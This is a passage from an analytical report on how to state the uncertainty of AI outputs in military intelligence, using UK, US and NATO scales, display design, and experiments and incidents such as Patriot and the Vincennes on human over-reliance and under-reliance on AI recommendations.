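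The disagreement affects how much the 90% matters. If analysts examined every case independently, the flags were their starting material, and they could have caught many of the 10% that were wrong. If they checked only that the target was a man, they let nearly all of those errors through. The military's 2024 statement gives no error rate for Lavender or for the analysts. The military's incident reviews could help to supply one, but only if they also covered strikes that nobody had complained about.

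## Stating uncertainty in words, figures and displays

Staff who know how far to trust an AI output still have to explain this to people who will not read the test report. The explanation may be two sentences for a minister or a coloured symbol for an operator. Intelligence agencies have standard wording for uncertainty, but they designed it for human judgements.

### The British and American scales

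The ranges below come from the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), which sets out the Probability Yardstick, and ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. ODNI oversees the American intelligence agencies.

| UK term | UK range | US terms | US range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to about 5% | Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% |
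| Highly unlikely | about 10–20% | Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | about 25–35% | Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | about 40% to below 50% | Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | about 55–75% | Likely; probable | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | about 80–90% | Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | about 95% to below 100% | Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% |

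Unlike the American scale, the British scale has gaps between its ranges, so an analyst who thinks the chance is 78% has to round up or down. It has no term for exactly 50%.

The two scales differ most near the middle. A 42% chance of an attack is a "realistic possibility" on the British scale and "unlikely" on the American one, and an official would probably prepare more seriously after hearing the first. NATO's 2016 doctrine has a third scale with five terms, on which "likely" runs from 60% to 90%. An 85% chance is therefore "highly likely" on the British scale, "very likely" on the American and "likely" on NATO's. Staff in a joint headquarters can avoid this confusion by writing the range next to the term.

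The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* tell analysts to use the Yardstick and to explain any other probability language. An analyst who copies a recogniser's "0.87" into an assessment should therefore explain what the number means.

### Stating how good the evidence is

In the British system, analysts give a judgement an Analytical Confidence Rating of high, moderate or low. According to the UK government, they choose the rating by assessing the information behind the judgement, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is. They add a statement explaining where the remaining uncertainty comes from, how it affects the judgement and, where appropriate, what would increase confidence.

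The official guide does not mention AI, but its categories can cover it. The model's training data and error rates belong under information, and whether anyone checked the output belongs under rigour. An enemy who keeps changing camouflage makes the subject more volatile.

The American directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. A hurried reader of "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" may remember "high" and "attack". The directive also tells analysts to explain what causes the uncertainty and, where appropriate, what signs would change it.

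Putting probability and confidence in separate sentences doesn't fully stop readers from confusing them. *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence* (Irwin and Mandel, 2023) tested how 41 intelligence analysts and several hundred other people understood these terms, and both groups confused them. Changing the confidence level should mainly have changed the width of the range of probabilities they thought plausible, but it had more effect on their best estimate. A written reason for the confidence level is therefore probably more useful than the level itself, because "we have only one image" is harder to mistake for a probability than "low confidence".

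### Why Iraq led to stricter practice

According to the UK government, the Yardstick originated with Britain's Defence Intelligence, which developed a common scale in the early 2000s, and an updated form later spread to other agencies. The Butler Review did not create the scale, but it gave the government a reason to impose common standards.

In 2002, the UK government published a claim that Iraq could use chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. The Butler Review concluded that the government should not have published this without stating what sort of weapon the claim was thought to concern. Intelligence staff believed it referred to battlefield weapons, but many readers imagined long-range missiles.

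Hughes and colleagues summarise the review as calling for assessments based on a wide range of information, clear statements about the reliability of sources, and a culture in which people challenge each other's judgements. Analysts should also separate confirmed facts from interpretation and speculation. In 2005 the government created the post of Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), which maintains the standards for more than 1,700 analysts, according to the Joint Intelligence Organisation. The Chilcot Inquiry of 2016 added that readers must understand how robust the evidence is before they decide.

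The United States had a similar experience with its October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, which used terms for confidence without explaining them, as the National Intelligence University recounts. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring reviews of whether intelligence products express uncertainty properly, and the first version of Directive 203 followed in 2007.

### NATO's letters and numbers

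NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures* is the common basis for intelligence work in the alliance's operations. NATO forces grade each incoming report with a letter for the source and a number for the information:

| Source | Information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
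| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

A report graded B2 comes from a usually reliable source and is probably true. This grading system suits a human informant better than a recogniser. If a drone's camera works perfectly but its recogniser has never been tested in snow, it is unclear whether the reliability letter should describe the camera, the recogniser or both. A recogniser may warrant a B in the desert but an F in a snowy forest, so staff need to grade it for the conditions of the day.

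A different problem with the number is that a careless analyst could give a 1 because two recognisers agree, even if the same decoy would fool both.

In *Assessment and Communication of Uncertainty in Intelligence to Support Decision-Making* (2020), SAS-114, a NATO research group led by the Canadian psychologist David Mandel, criticised the terms in these scales as vague. "Usually reliable" does not specify how often, and the system has no rule for combining the letter and the number into a judgement. Assessors also tend to give matching grades, such as B2 or C3, although the doctrine treats the two scales as independent.

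### New rules for AI

The most specific official rule on AI is the US directive *Artificial Intelligence* (ODNI, 2025), also known as Directive 505. It requires agencies to tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, for example with a watermark. Agencies may omit this notice for operational or security reasons, or to protect sources and methods. Staff remain accountable for analysis that draws on AI, and must be able to challenge and reject the AI's findings. Agencies must also design AI so that analysts can still meet the standards in Directive 203.

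A watermark shows that AI was involved, but not how far to trust the output. It looks the same whether the model is right 95% or 55% of the time. The directive sets no standard terms for a model's reliability, so analysts have to supply that information themselves.

A separate American standard covers how analysts cite open-source and commercial information, including AI-backed services. It replaced a 2017 document that was not available to the public. Eliot Jardines of the OSINT Foundation told ExecutiveGov that the new standard has made such sources much easier to cite.

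A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center (2024) calls for an update to Directive 203 to clarify who owns an analysis that AI helped to produce. It emphasizes two existing standards, on separating information from assumptions and on considering alternative explanations. Both are relevant to language models, whose summaries can mix a reported fact and a guess in one smooth sentence.

Summaries can also change a stated probability. If an analyst wrote "highly likely" and a language model shortens it to "probably", the range on the British scale drops from 80–90% to 55–75%. Anyone who checks a summary should compare its probability terms with those in the original.

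### The case for words and the case for numbers

Many agencies prefer to state uncertainty in words, although people have long known that readers interpret the same words differently. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had overseen the estimate, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but a State Department official had understood much lower odds. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

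Researchers who questioned 240 American intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers found reasonable agreement about the meaning of "likely" and "probable" but none about "possible". Official lists of standard terms do not guarantee consistency. *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis* (Dhami, 2018) found that analysts used a wide variety of phrases, did not use all the standard ones and sometimes gave them different meanings.

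The UK government argues for using words instead of figures because most intelligence judgements, it says, do not come from quantitative data, so "55%" would look more precise than it is. Many readers also find words easier to understand. Hughes and colleagues cite evidence given to Britain's Covid-19 Inquiry that Boris Johnson struggled with statistics and graphs as prime minister during the pandemic.

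An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, an American security publication, objects even to the standard list of words. It gives a first-hand account of debates about whether something was "likely" or "very likely" when the customer needed to know only that it was likely. It argues that the best intelligence often comes in an email or a telephone call, where a seven-point scale is a nuisance. Yet the piece uses a number to clarify its own wording, calling analysts "quite unlikely" to use the official scale and adding in brackets that this means less than 30% of the time.

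Mandel and other members of SAS-114 favour stating probabilities as numbers. The strongest evidence for this comes from *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018), which analysed nearly 900,000 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament. Rounding the forecasts to seven broad categories made them less accurate, so the extra precision had contained information. The best forecasters lost the most accuracy. But tournament forecasters answer questions with clear outcomes and find out how they did, whereas intelligence analysts often do not.

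In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser gave national security professionals assessments in words or figures. Those who received figures were less willing to support risky action and more open to collecting further information, which contradicts the common fear that numbers make leaders reckless. The drawback was that using numbers increased participants' overconfidence when they had to estimate probabilities themselves. America's Defense Intelligence Agency ran its own trial as early as January 1976, when it began putting percentages in two of its main product lines.

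Giving both a verbal term and a number is a sensible compromise if the number comes directly after the term. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people statements that used the American terms. Without a key, their interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time. When the range followed the term in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", the figure rose to 66%. Putting the ranges in a table that opened in another window, or in a note that appeared under the mouse pointer, helped little. A yardstick printed on the last page of a briefing probably helps little too.

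The British argument for using words is weaker for AI outputs, because testing a recogniser produces quantitative evidence. "Right in 39 of 60 cases" is more precise and more honest than "likely". But an untested score of 0.87 gives the false precision that the British guide is meant to prevent. Analysts should give a figure when they have a record to support it, and a verbal term with its probability range when they are relying on judgement.

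### What British officials wanted to know

From June 2023 to January 2024, Hughes and colleagues studied how to present intelligence that AI had helped produce. They interviewed or held discussions with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials, then ran the exercise on election security with 16 senior officials.

The senior officials wanted other sources to back up the AI. They considered its output enough to begin an investigation and decide what to collect next, but not enough on its own for high-stakes action. Only a minority asked how the model had been trained and tested, or how well it had performed in the past. Officials who understood the technology led the conversation, and those who did not were left out of parts of it. One participant would not have made a policy decision without first talking to an expert about the model.

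The exercise shows that one level of detail will not suit everyone in the room, but it is weaker evidence of how officials behave in a real crisis. The participants knew that researchers were watching, as Hughes and colleagues acknowledge. They could also put questions to an expert, who may not be available to a minister in the middle of the night.

The study made six recommendations:

- PHIA should write guidance with standard terms for the limits of AI, and state when analysts must mention that they used it.
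- Final assessments should be readable by anyone, with technical details available on request.
- The UK Intelligence Assessment Academy should find out what training analysts need.
- Decision-makers and their staff should be offered training too.
- Experts should offer short, optional briefings just before high-stakes meetings.
- Government should accredit AI systems against minimum standards, and each organisation should then check that a system suits a particular problem.

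The public British guide came out eleven months after the study and contains no terms for AI. The first recommendation may still have been adopted, because the guide explains the system to readers, and analysts may have received separate instructions.

### What a single rating leaves out

The study's most questionable idea is its single "statistical confidence" rating, which combines a model's accuracy and historic consistency. Two models with identical ratings can be useful for very different things, although busy readers do need something short and British practice already condenses much other information.

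Suppose 100 of 10,000 vehicles are missile launchers. Two recognisers each classify 9,900 vehicles correctly, so both are 99% accurate, and both do equally well month after month.

| | First recogniser | Second recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers found | 90 | 10 |
| Launchers missed | 10 | 90 |
| False alarms | 90 | 10 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 50% | 50% |

Alarms from the two recognisers deserve equal trust, but the absence of an alarm is weaker evidence when it comes from the second. A minister who reads that "software found no launchers near the airfield" has some reason for reassurance if the first recogniser was used and almost none if the second was, yet both would receive the same rating.

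A model's past consistency is also weak evidence of how it will perform in new conditions. It may have been steady for a year because conditions changed little. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which 91% of machine-learning models got worse over time.

The single rating then influences both the Yardstick term and the statement of analytic confidence. An analyst who knows a model is untested in snow might lower the likelihood from "highly likely" to "likely" and the confidence from moderate to low. Sometimes both changes are right, but if the analyst has no reason to think the model gives more false alarms in snow, only the confidence should fall.

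Technical details on request would help readers who know what to ask for. For other readers, analysts should include with the rating the weakness that matters most to the decision, such as "this software misses most launchers in woodland".

### On the operator's screen

Operators have less time to read, so their displays rely on symbols. Under the NATO and American standards for map symbols, the frame's shape shows whose side something is on. A friendly unit has a rectangle, a hostile one a diamond, a neutral one a square and an unknown one a four-lobed shape.

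The standards also have terms for doubt. "Pending" means nobody has evaluated the object yet, while "unknown" means somebody has evaluated it but could not identify it, so a pending object may need only a moment's attention, while an unknown one needs new information. "Suspect" means an object's behaviour, origin or other features indicate that it may be hostile, and its symbol is a dashed diamond. Dashed frames can also mark units that planners expect but have not yet seen, so an operator has to know which meaning applies.

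These symbols show doubt about an object's allegiance but not about its type. If a recogniser's output leaves it uncertain whether a vehicle is a launcher or a lorry, a sharp launcher icon in a red diamond hides that uncertainty. The standards provide text fields beside the symbol for the letter-and-number grade and the date and time, but operators often hide such fields to reduce clutter.

Designers have also tried showing uncertainty by changing the icon itself. Finger and Bisantz (2002), in *Utilizing graphical formats to convey uncertainty in a decision-making task*, asked volunteers to identify radar contacts as friendly or hostile. Volunteers saw either icons that were more degraded when the identity was less certain, clear icons with probabilities, or degraded icons with probabilities. Degraded icons alone worked as well as the other displays, and better on some measures. MacEachren,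 Roth and colleagues (2012), in *Visual Semiotics & Uncertainty Visualization*, found that people readily understand fuzziness as a sign of uncertainty, but that making colours less vivid, which designers often recommend, worked poorly.

Blurring has a serious drawback for military use because a faint symbol looks unimportant. A vehicle with a 20% chance of being a launcher about to fire may be the most urgent thing on the map. The display should therefore show danger and uncertainty separately, perhaps by blurring the icon but keeping a bright frame around it.

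Pictures of a range can also mislead. American hurricane maps show the possible path of a storm as a cone that widens with time. *Non-expert interpretations of hurricane forecast uncertainty visualizations* (Ruginski, Boone and colleagues, 2016) found that people who saw the cone tended to think the storm would grow. *The advantages of predictive interval forecasts for non-expert users and the impact of visualizations* (Savelli and Joslyn, 2013) found that some people mistook a drawn range for tomorrow's high temperature for the day's high and low, even with a key, and that written ranges caused far less confusion.

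An operator could easily make the same mistake with a military map. A lorry seen 30 minutes ago and able to drive at 40 km/h could now be anywhere within 20 kilometres, an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres. A circle of that size shows the uncertainty accurately, but a tired operator might read it as a large enemy force or a danger zone. The label "last seen 06:10, may have moved 20 km" is less eye-catching but less likely to be misread.

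Data goes out of date faster for some objects than for others. A two-hour-old position is nearly useless for a lorry but still good for a bridge, so a single time limit for every record would produce many pointless warnings and miss some important ones. Designers should set a limit for each type of object based on how quickly it moves or changes use. They also have to decide what happens when someone ignores the warning, a question the strike in Minab made urgent.

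Most experiments on displays tested students or members of the public on simple tasks that involved no danger. They are good evidence about which displays people misread, but weaker evidence about what helps a trained crew under pressure. A force should test a new display with its own operators and ask them what each symbol means.

### One detection, three readers

Suppose a drone films a vehicle at the edge of a snowy wood at 06:40, and the recogniser labels it "missile launcher, 0.87". The unit has followed up 60 earlier detections with similar scores and found that 39 (65%) were launchers. With so few cases, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 52% and 76%. All 60 detections date from the autumn, before it snowed, so the rate may be different in snow.

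The unit's record supports only "likely", although 0.87 corresponds to "highly likely" on the British scale. The table shows how to communicate this likelihood to each reader.

| | Operator, on the screen at 06:44 | Analyst, in a report | Minister, in an assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Likelihood** | "Launcher? About 2 in 3 like this were right." | "Likely (55–75%). The raw score was 0.87, but only 39 of 60 similar detections proved right." | "A missile launcher is likely (55–75%) to be at the edge of the wood." |
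| **Quality of the evidence** | "One camera. Image 4 min old." | "Low confidence. We have one image, which an analyst has examined, and no intercepts or other sensors." | "We have low confidence in this judgement, because it depends on one image that AI picked out." |
| **Main known gap** | "Decoys in area. Not tested in snow." | "We have not ruled out a decoy. The follow-up record contains no detections in snow." | "The enemy uses decoys in this area, and this may be one." |
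| **What would change the judgement** | "Look for heat, tracks, crew." | "Engine heat, fresh tracks or a crew would raise the likelihood. A flimsy frame or a missing engine would lower it sharply. A drone with a thermal camera arrives at 08:00." | "A second drone will look at 08:00, and we will then update this assessment." |

All three versions use the same estimate, but only the analyst sees the raw score. The operator's version leaves out the word "confidence", which an operator would probably take to mean the score. The minister's version gives likelihood and confidence in separate sentences, as the American directive requires, and mentions AI.

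The minister's text is four sentences long, and someone will want to shorten it. "Launcher likely at wood" keeps the likelihood but omits every reason to wait until 08:00. If space is short, "Launcher likely at wood, possible decoy, checking at 08:00" is better. The analyst should also keep a list of everyone who received the first version, because they will all need the correction if the second drone finds a decoy.

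## How people use the uncertainty they are shown

A statement of uncertainty is useful only if it changes what the reader does. An operator who reads "about 2 in 3 like this were right" may still treat every detection as a launcher, or start ignoring the software. Researchers have studied both reactions for decades, but seldom with soldiers or intelligence analysts.

### Measuring reliance

Over-reliance means trusting a system more than its accuracy justifies, and under-reliance means trusting it less. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what it does not flag, leads to over-reliance. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable. Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's right outputs and rejecting its wrong ones, as far as the available information allows.

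To measure reliance, experimenters compare people's decisions with both the advice and the right answer. Suppose an operator reviews 100 yes-or-no outputs, of which 80 are right:

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right (80)** | 76: appropriate | 4: under-reliance |
| **Output is wrong (20)** | 15: over-reliance | 5: appropriate |

The operator accepts 15 of the 20 wrong outputs, an over-reliance rate of 75%. Some papers divide by all 100 cases instead, which gives 15% and makes the same behaviour look much milder. The operator rejects 4 of the 80 correct outputs, an under-reliance rate of 5%. The operator's final decisions are right in 81 cases, only one more than the software would have got right alone.

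These counts depend on how decisions turned out, which can be unfair to the operator. If an output is right 95% of the time and the operator has no other information, accepting it is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a CSET brief (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong output, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. The main experiments with military tasks have measured only errors of commission, so they provide little evidence about how often operators overlook a launcher that the recogniser never flagged.

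### A probability beside the prediction

*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023), from the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Texas at Dallas, is the most direct test of whether uncertainty figures help. It reports two online experiments with members of the public. In the first, 445 people read descriptions of individuals from one of three public datasets (census records, German credit records or student records) and chose between two outcomes, such as whether a student would pass or fail a class. Everyone did 8 practice trials and 40 test trials, and learned after each one whether they had been right.

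One group had no AI, another saw the AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with a picture of its probability. The AI was right in 88% of the census cases, 76% of the credit cases and 82% of the student cases, while guessing would have been right half the time.

Seeing the prediction made people much more accurate, and seeing the probability as well made them slightly more accurate still. Judging by the test statistics (t = 9.91 for adding the prediction, t = 2.36 for adding the probability), the second improvement was about a quarter the size of the first. It was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). People who saw the probability also had a better sense of when they were right, and they took no longer to decide.

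Only 2 of the 150 people who saw just the prediction were more accurate than the AI alone, as were only 7 of the 148 who also saw the probability. Most of the others would have done better by accepting every prediction. But the participants had the same information as the AI, whereas an analyst with an intercept or a second image that the AI lacked would have a real basis for overruling it.

The second experiment, with 600 people, compared four ways of showing uncertainty: a single probability or a range, each drawn as a needle or as a set of dots. Neither the use of a range nor the style of drawing made a significant difference to accuracy or to how well people judged their own answers. This gives designers some reassurance, but only for simple choices between two options.

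The main limitation is that the researchers used the true answers to prepare the uncertainty figures. They made 100 slightly altered copies of each record, ran the model on all of them and took the range of the resulting probabilities. They then checked the figures against the true answers and kept the model with the best Brier scores. Marusich and colleagues write that this method would be "reckless and naive" without the true answers. No deployed system has them, so the experiments are evidence of what good uncertainty figures could achieve. They do not establish that the figures real operators see will help, and poor figures could do harm.

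The check on the figures was also weaker than it looks. For a yes-or-no prediction, the squared error is below 0.25 whenever the model favours the right answer, so right predictions will almost automatically have low Brier scores. These low scores do not show that predictions made with 80% confidence were right 80% of the time.

Short lists of labels can help too. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) compared conformal prediction sets, which grow longer when the model is less certain, with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage guarantee. People were more accurate with the conformal sets.

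### Fluent answers

Readers of a language model's answer often see no probability. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared models' internal confidence with that of people who had read the models' answers and explanations. The models' confidence matched the accuracy of the answers much better than the readers' confidence did. On multiple-choice questions, the gap arose mainly because readers overestimated the models' accuracy.

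The models' standard explanations therefore left out useful information the models had about their own reliability. Newer models are more accurate, but an analyst who passes on their text should still state separately how far to trust it, based on something other than how well it reads.

### An adviser that admitted it could be wrong

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how far people would follow a robot's advice in a simulated drone war. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol marking each place as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. They answered, rated their confidence, heard the robot's assessment and answered again, then chose whether to fire a missile.

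The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. In fact, its advice was random, and it disagreed with them half the time. They repeated the task 12 times and never learned whether they had been right.

| | First experiment: 135 people in a laboratory | Second experiment: 423 people online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
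| Answers that were right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Identifications reversed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions on firing reversed after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

These people relied far too heavily on the robot, but their behaviour was less foolish than it appears from the figures. In the second experiment they rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, so they had good reason to defer to it. Their mistake was believing that the robot was better at the task. The robot's general warning did not correct that belief, and an error rate would have been more useful.

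People deferred to the software mostly when they were unsure. In the first experiment, those who reversed their answer had rated their initial confidence at 49% on average, compared with 66% for those who kept it. This is reasonable if the software does well on hard cases, but haze may make recognition harder for the software as well as for the person.

The robot's appearance made little difference in the second experiment. People reversed 67.9% of their identifications when a talking humanoid robot gave a different answer and 65.1% when a plain machine displayed a different answer in a text box. An ordinary military screen could therefore be about as persuasive as a humanoid robot.

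Holbrook and colleagues point out that the task does not resemble real military target identification. The participants were students and online volunteers, and they relied on their memory of a glimpse that lasted less than a second. A trained operator who can replay the video should be harder to sway, but nobody has shown by how much.

### Civilians and cadets identify aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile within seven or ten seconds. After answering, participants usually received advice attributed to either an AI or a human analyst. They were also told that the adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it. The advice was right or wrong at random.

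Horowitz and Kahn found that how willing people were to change an answer on the AI's advice depended on their background in AI, a combined measure of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated switching rate was 20% for people with the least background, rose to 25% as background increased and fell to 16% for people with the most. They see this as a form of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding.

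The curve is only suggestive evidence of over-reliance, because some of the advice was right and switching was therefore not always a mistake. Its upper end is also uncertain, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. The survey compared different people at one time, so it cannot show that taking a course would change a person's switching in the way the curve suggests.

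Participants who had identified every aircraft correctly during practice changed their answers about 20% of the time when the AI was described as well tested and 16% when it was described as still in testing. Those who had done badly during practice, and so were least able to check the AI, followed it more often, and the description of its testing made little difference to them.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier trials, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9.0%. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting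 for differences such as practice scores and background in AI.

The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser was well tested as when told it was still in testing, while the civilians barely distinguished between the two.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that under-reliance was the more common error. The 45% figure is probably misleading. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their count of 516 is close to the total number of easier trials with AI advice, which is about 519 (236 cadets with five easier trials each, 44% of them with advice). The count therefore seems to include cadets who already agreed with the AI's correct answer and had no reason to switch.

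### Serving officers and analysts

Evidence about more experienced staff is thinner. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, compared advice from a robot and a human. Many participants doubted that a machine could understand right and wrong. One called the robot "useful for intel, but I do not particularly trust it for advice". None mentioned following the robot blindly, but people's written reasons are weak evidence of what influenced them. The result suggests that trust depends on the task, and that staff may accept a machine's identification of a vehicle but reject its view on whether to attack.

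The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory project has no results from analysts yet. When it published *Yes, No, Maybe So* in July 2025, its researchers had not begun interviewing analysts at four national laboratories. They plan to ask the analysts how they interpret AI outputs that show uncertainty in different formats. The interviews should show which formats analysts prefer, but measuring how much analysts rely on the outputs will require a controlled experiment, which the researchers suggest as a later step.

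Salimzadeh and colleagues found in 2024 that people relied on AI more in complex and uncertain tasks than in simple ones, but less appropriately. Military staff are likely to want AI most for those complex and uncertain tasks. In a 2025 study of intelligence analysis, Dhami and colleagues found that analysts interpreted uncertainty inconsistently whether they saw it in words or in pictures.

### Patriot and AEGIS

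Experiments that last minutes do not reproduce the months of training and habit that a real crew brings to each decision. The US Army's Patriot air defence system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In two of them it misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died.

The CSET brief on automation bias traces these incidents largely to choices the Army had made. Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default because crews have very little time to stop a ballistic missile. Critics said that training emphasised "rote drills" over judgement, and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had added to crews' trust in it. In some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified aircraft. Requiring human approval did not prevent the mistake because the crew had learned to react quickly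 and trust the system. A 2005 Defense Science Board review also found fault with the displays, software and operating procedures.

The US Navy's AEGIS system can do much the same things, but the Navy trained its crews to rely more on their own judgement. Several sailors help identify each aircraft, and a 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment that tells friend from foe might be faulty. This approach has also failed. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. They were fighting Iranian boats at the time and had received warnings of an attack. The crew reported that a military aircraft was descending, although AEGIS had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing.

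Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin describe this as algorithm aversion, in which the crew rejected a correct output. According to the CSET brief, however, the crew did not seem to recognise what the system was showing them. The difference affects the remedy, because telling a crew to trust the system more will not help if they have misread the screen.

*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) offers another explanation for both the Patriot and the Vincennes accidents: software developers were too cut off from the people who used the systems. In an earlier Patriot accident, the system tracked missiles less precisely after running for a long time. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but they did not prioritise it because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long without restarting it. Practice in weighing uncertainty would not have helped a crew that had never heard of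 the fault. Training and software development both matter, and an inquiry that considers only "automation bias" may miss a defect that will also affect later crews.

### The case for rapid trust calibration

Crews from different countries may have to work together at short notice, using AI they have never seen before. Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, define trust calibration as matching one's trust in a system to how far the system deserves it. Coalition users need to do this quickly and for each output, because they have no time to learn a partner's system by trial and error. Tomsett and colleagues argue that an AI can help by explaining its outputs and by reporting its uncertainty, especially when an input is unlike its training data.

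They illustrate the idea with a recogniser that identifies enemy vehicles. In one case, the explanation shows that the recogniser based its label on a camouflage pattern. The analyst knows that the enemy uses this pattern on several types of vehicle, and so doubts the label. In another case, the enemy has introduced new camouflage. The recogniser reports high epistemic uncertainty, which warns the analyst not to trust its label.

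Marusich and colleagues cite a 2022 review of many studies, which found that adding explanations to predictions may not generally improve decisions more than giving the predictions alone. Explanations also left people overconfident when they read language model outputs. The analyst in the scenario benefits from the explanation only because they know a fact about camouflage that the recogniser lacks. Explanations are probably most useful to people with such knowledge and least useful to newcomers who are short of time.

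The evidence for showing uncertainty is better, but it does not establish that people can calibrate their trust quickly. Marusich's participants gained a little from unusually good uncertainty figures, after practice and with constant feedback. The West Point cadets adjusted to a one-line description of an adviser's testing, but the young civilians hardly did. The second case, like the hospital routes example, relies on the assumption that a network will report high uncertainty for anything unfamiliar.

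Later writers have sometimes treated the proposal as a finding. *Yes, No, Maybe So* cites it for the statement that explaining the reasons for uncertainty "enables rapid trust calibration", but Tomsett and colleagues argued from an invented scenario that they called "somewhat contrived". The idea is plausible but still needs testing with coalition staff, an unfamiliar system and realistic errors.

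### Training

The West Point results are the best evidence that military training can reduce over-reliance, but they don't isolate its effect. All cadets learn about AI and about decisions in war, but the academy also selects its students, and the cadets took the test three years after the civilians. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of practice answers right compared with 52% for the civilians, who were close to guessing. Cadets still followed wrong advice less often after the results were adjusted for practice scores, but such adjustments rarely remove every difference between groups.

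The content of the training probably matters more than its length. Lyell and Coiera found in a 2016 review that people made more automation-bias errors with systems that were always highly accurate than with systems whose accuracy varied. Operators get little practice at catching errors when a recogniser is right 99% of the time. Instructors should therefore put many wrong outputs into exercises, including missed targets, and tell trainees afterwards which ones they accepted.

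Operators also need practice without the AI. The CSET brief notes that automation has made flying much safer but gives pilots fewer chances to handle difficult situations themselves, so their skills may be weakest when they have to take over. It recommends that organisations set standards for how well users must understand a system, and consider retesting users when the system changes. By contrast, when Tesla updated the driver-assistance software in two million cars in 2023, it gave drivers only a written summary that they could ignore.

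### Deciding first

A unit can require operators to record their own answer before they see the AI's. For life-or-death decisions, Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate for a while before they receive the AI's advice, or showing the advice only when they ask for it. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures, known as cognitive forcing, reduced over-reliance when people planned healthy meals.

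Their own results show that deciding first is not enough. All their participants chose an answer and rated their confidence before hearing the robot, and most still deferred to it when it disagreed. Deciding first may have had some effect, but the experiment could not detect it because no group heard the robot first.

Recording a first answer also lets a unit measure its reliance on the AI. If operators changed 40 answers after seeing the AI's output, and later checks showed that 30 changes were corrections and 10 were new mistakes, the AI led to a net gain of 20 correct answers. Recording takes time, which a crew under missile attack does not have, so the practice suits planned strikes and written assessments better than air defence. The first answer also gives officials who want corroboration a human judgement formed independently of the AI's.

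### Feedback

People can learn how far to trust a system if they find out when it was wrong. Marusich's participants learned the correct answer after every trial and benefited from the AI, while Holbrook's never learned it and followed random advice. Feedback may not explain the difference, because the experiments also differed in the task and the quality of the advice, and neither compared people who received feedback with people who did not.

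Operators in the field often find out whether an output was right too late to learn much from it. A unit can instead run its recogniser on old cases with known answers and have operators review the outputs under realistic time pressure. The cases should resemble the current mission. Each operator should then see how often the recogniser was wrong, how often they caught its errors and how often they rejected a correct output.

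## Choosing to act, check or refer upward

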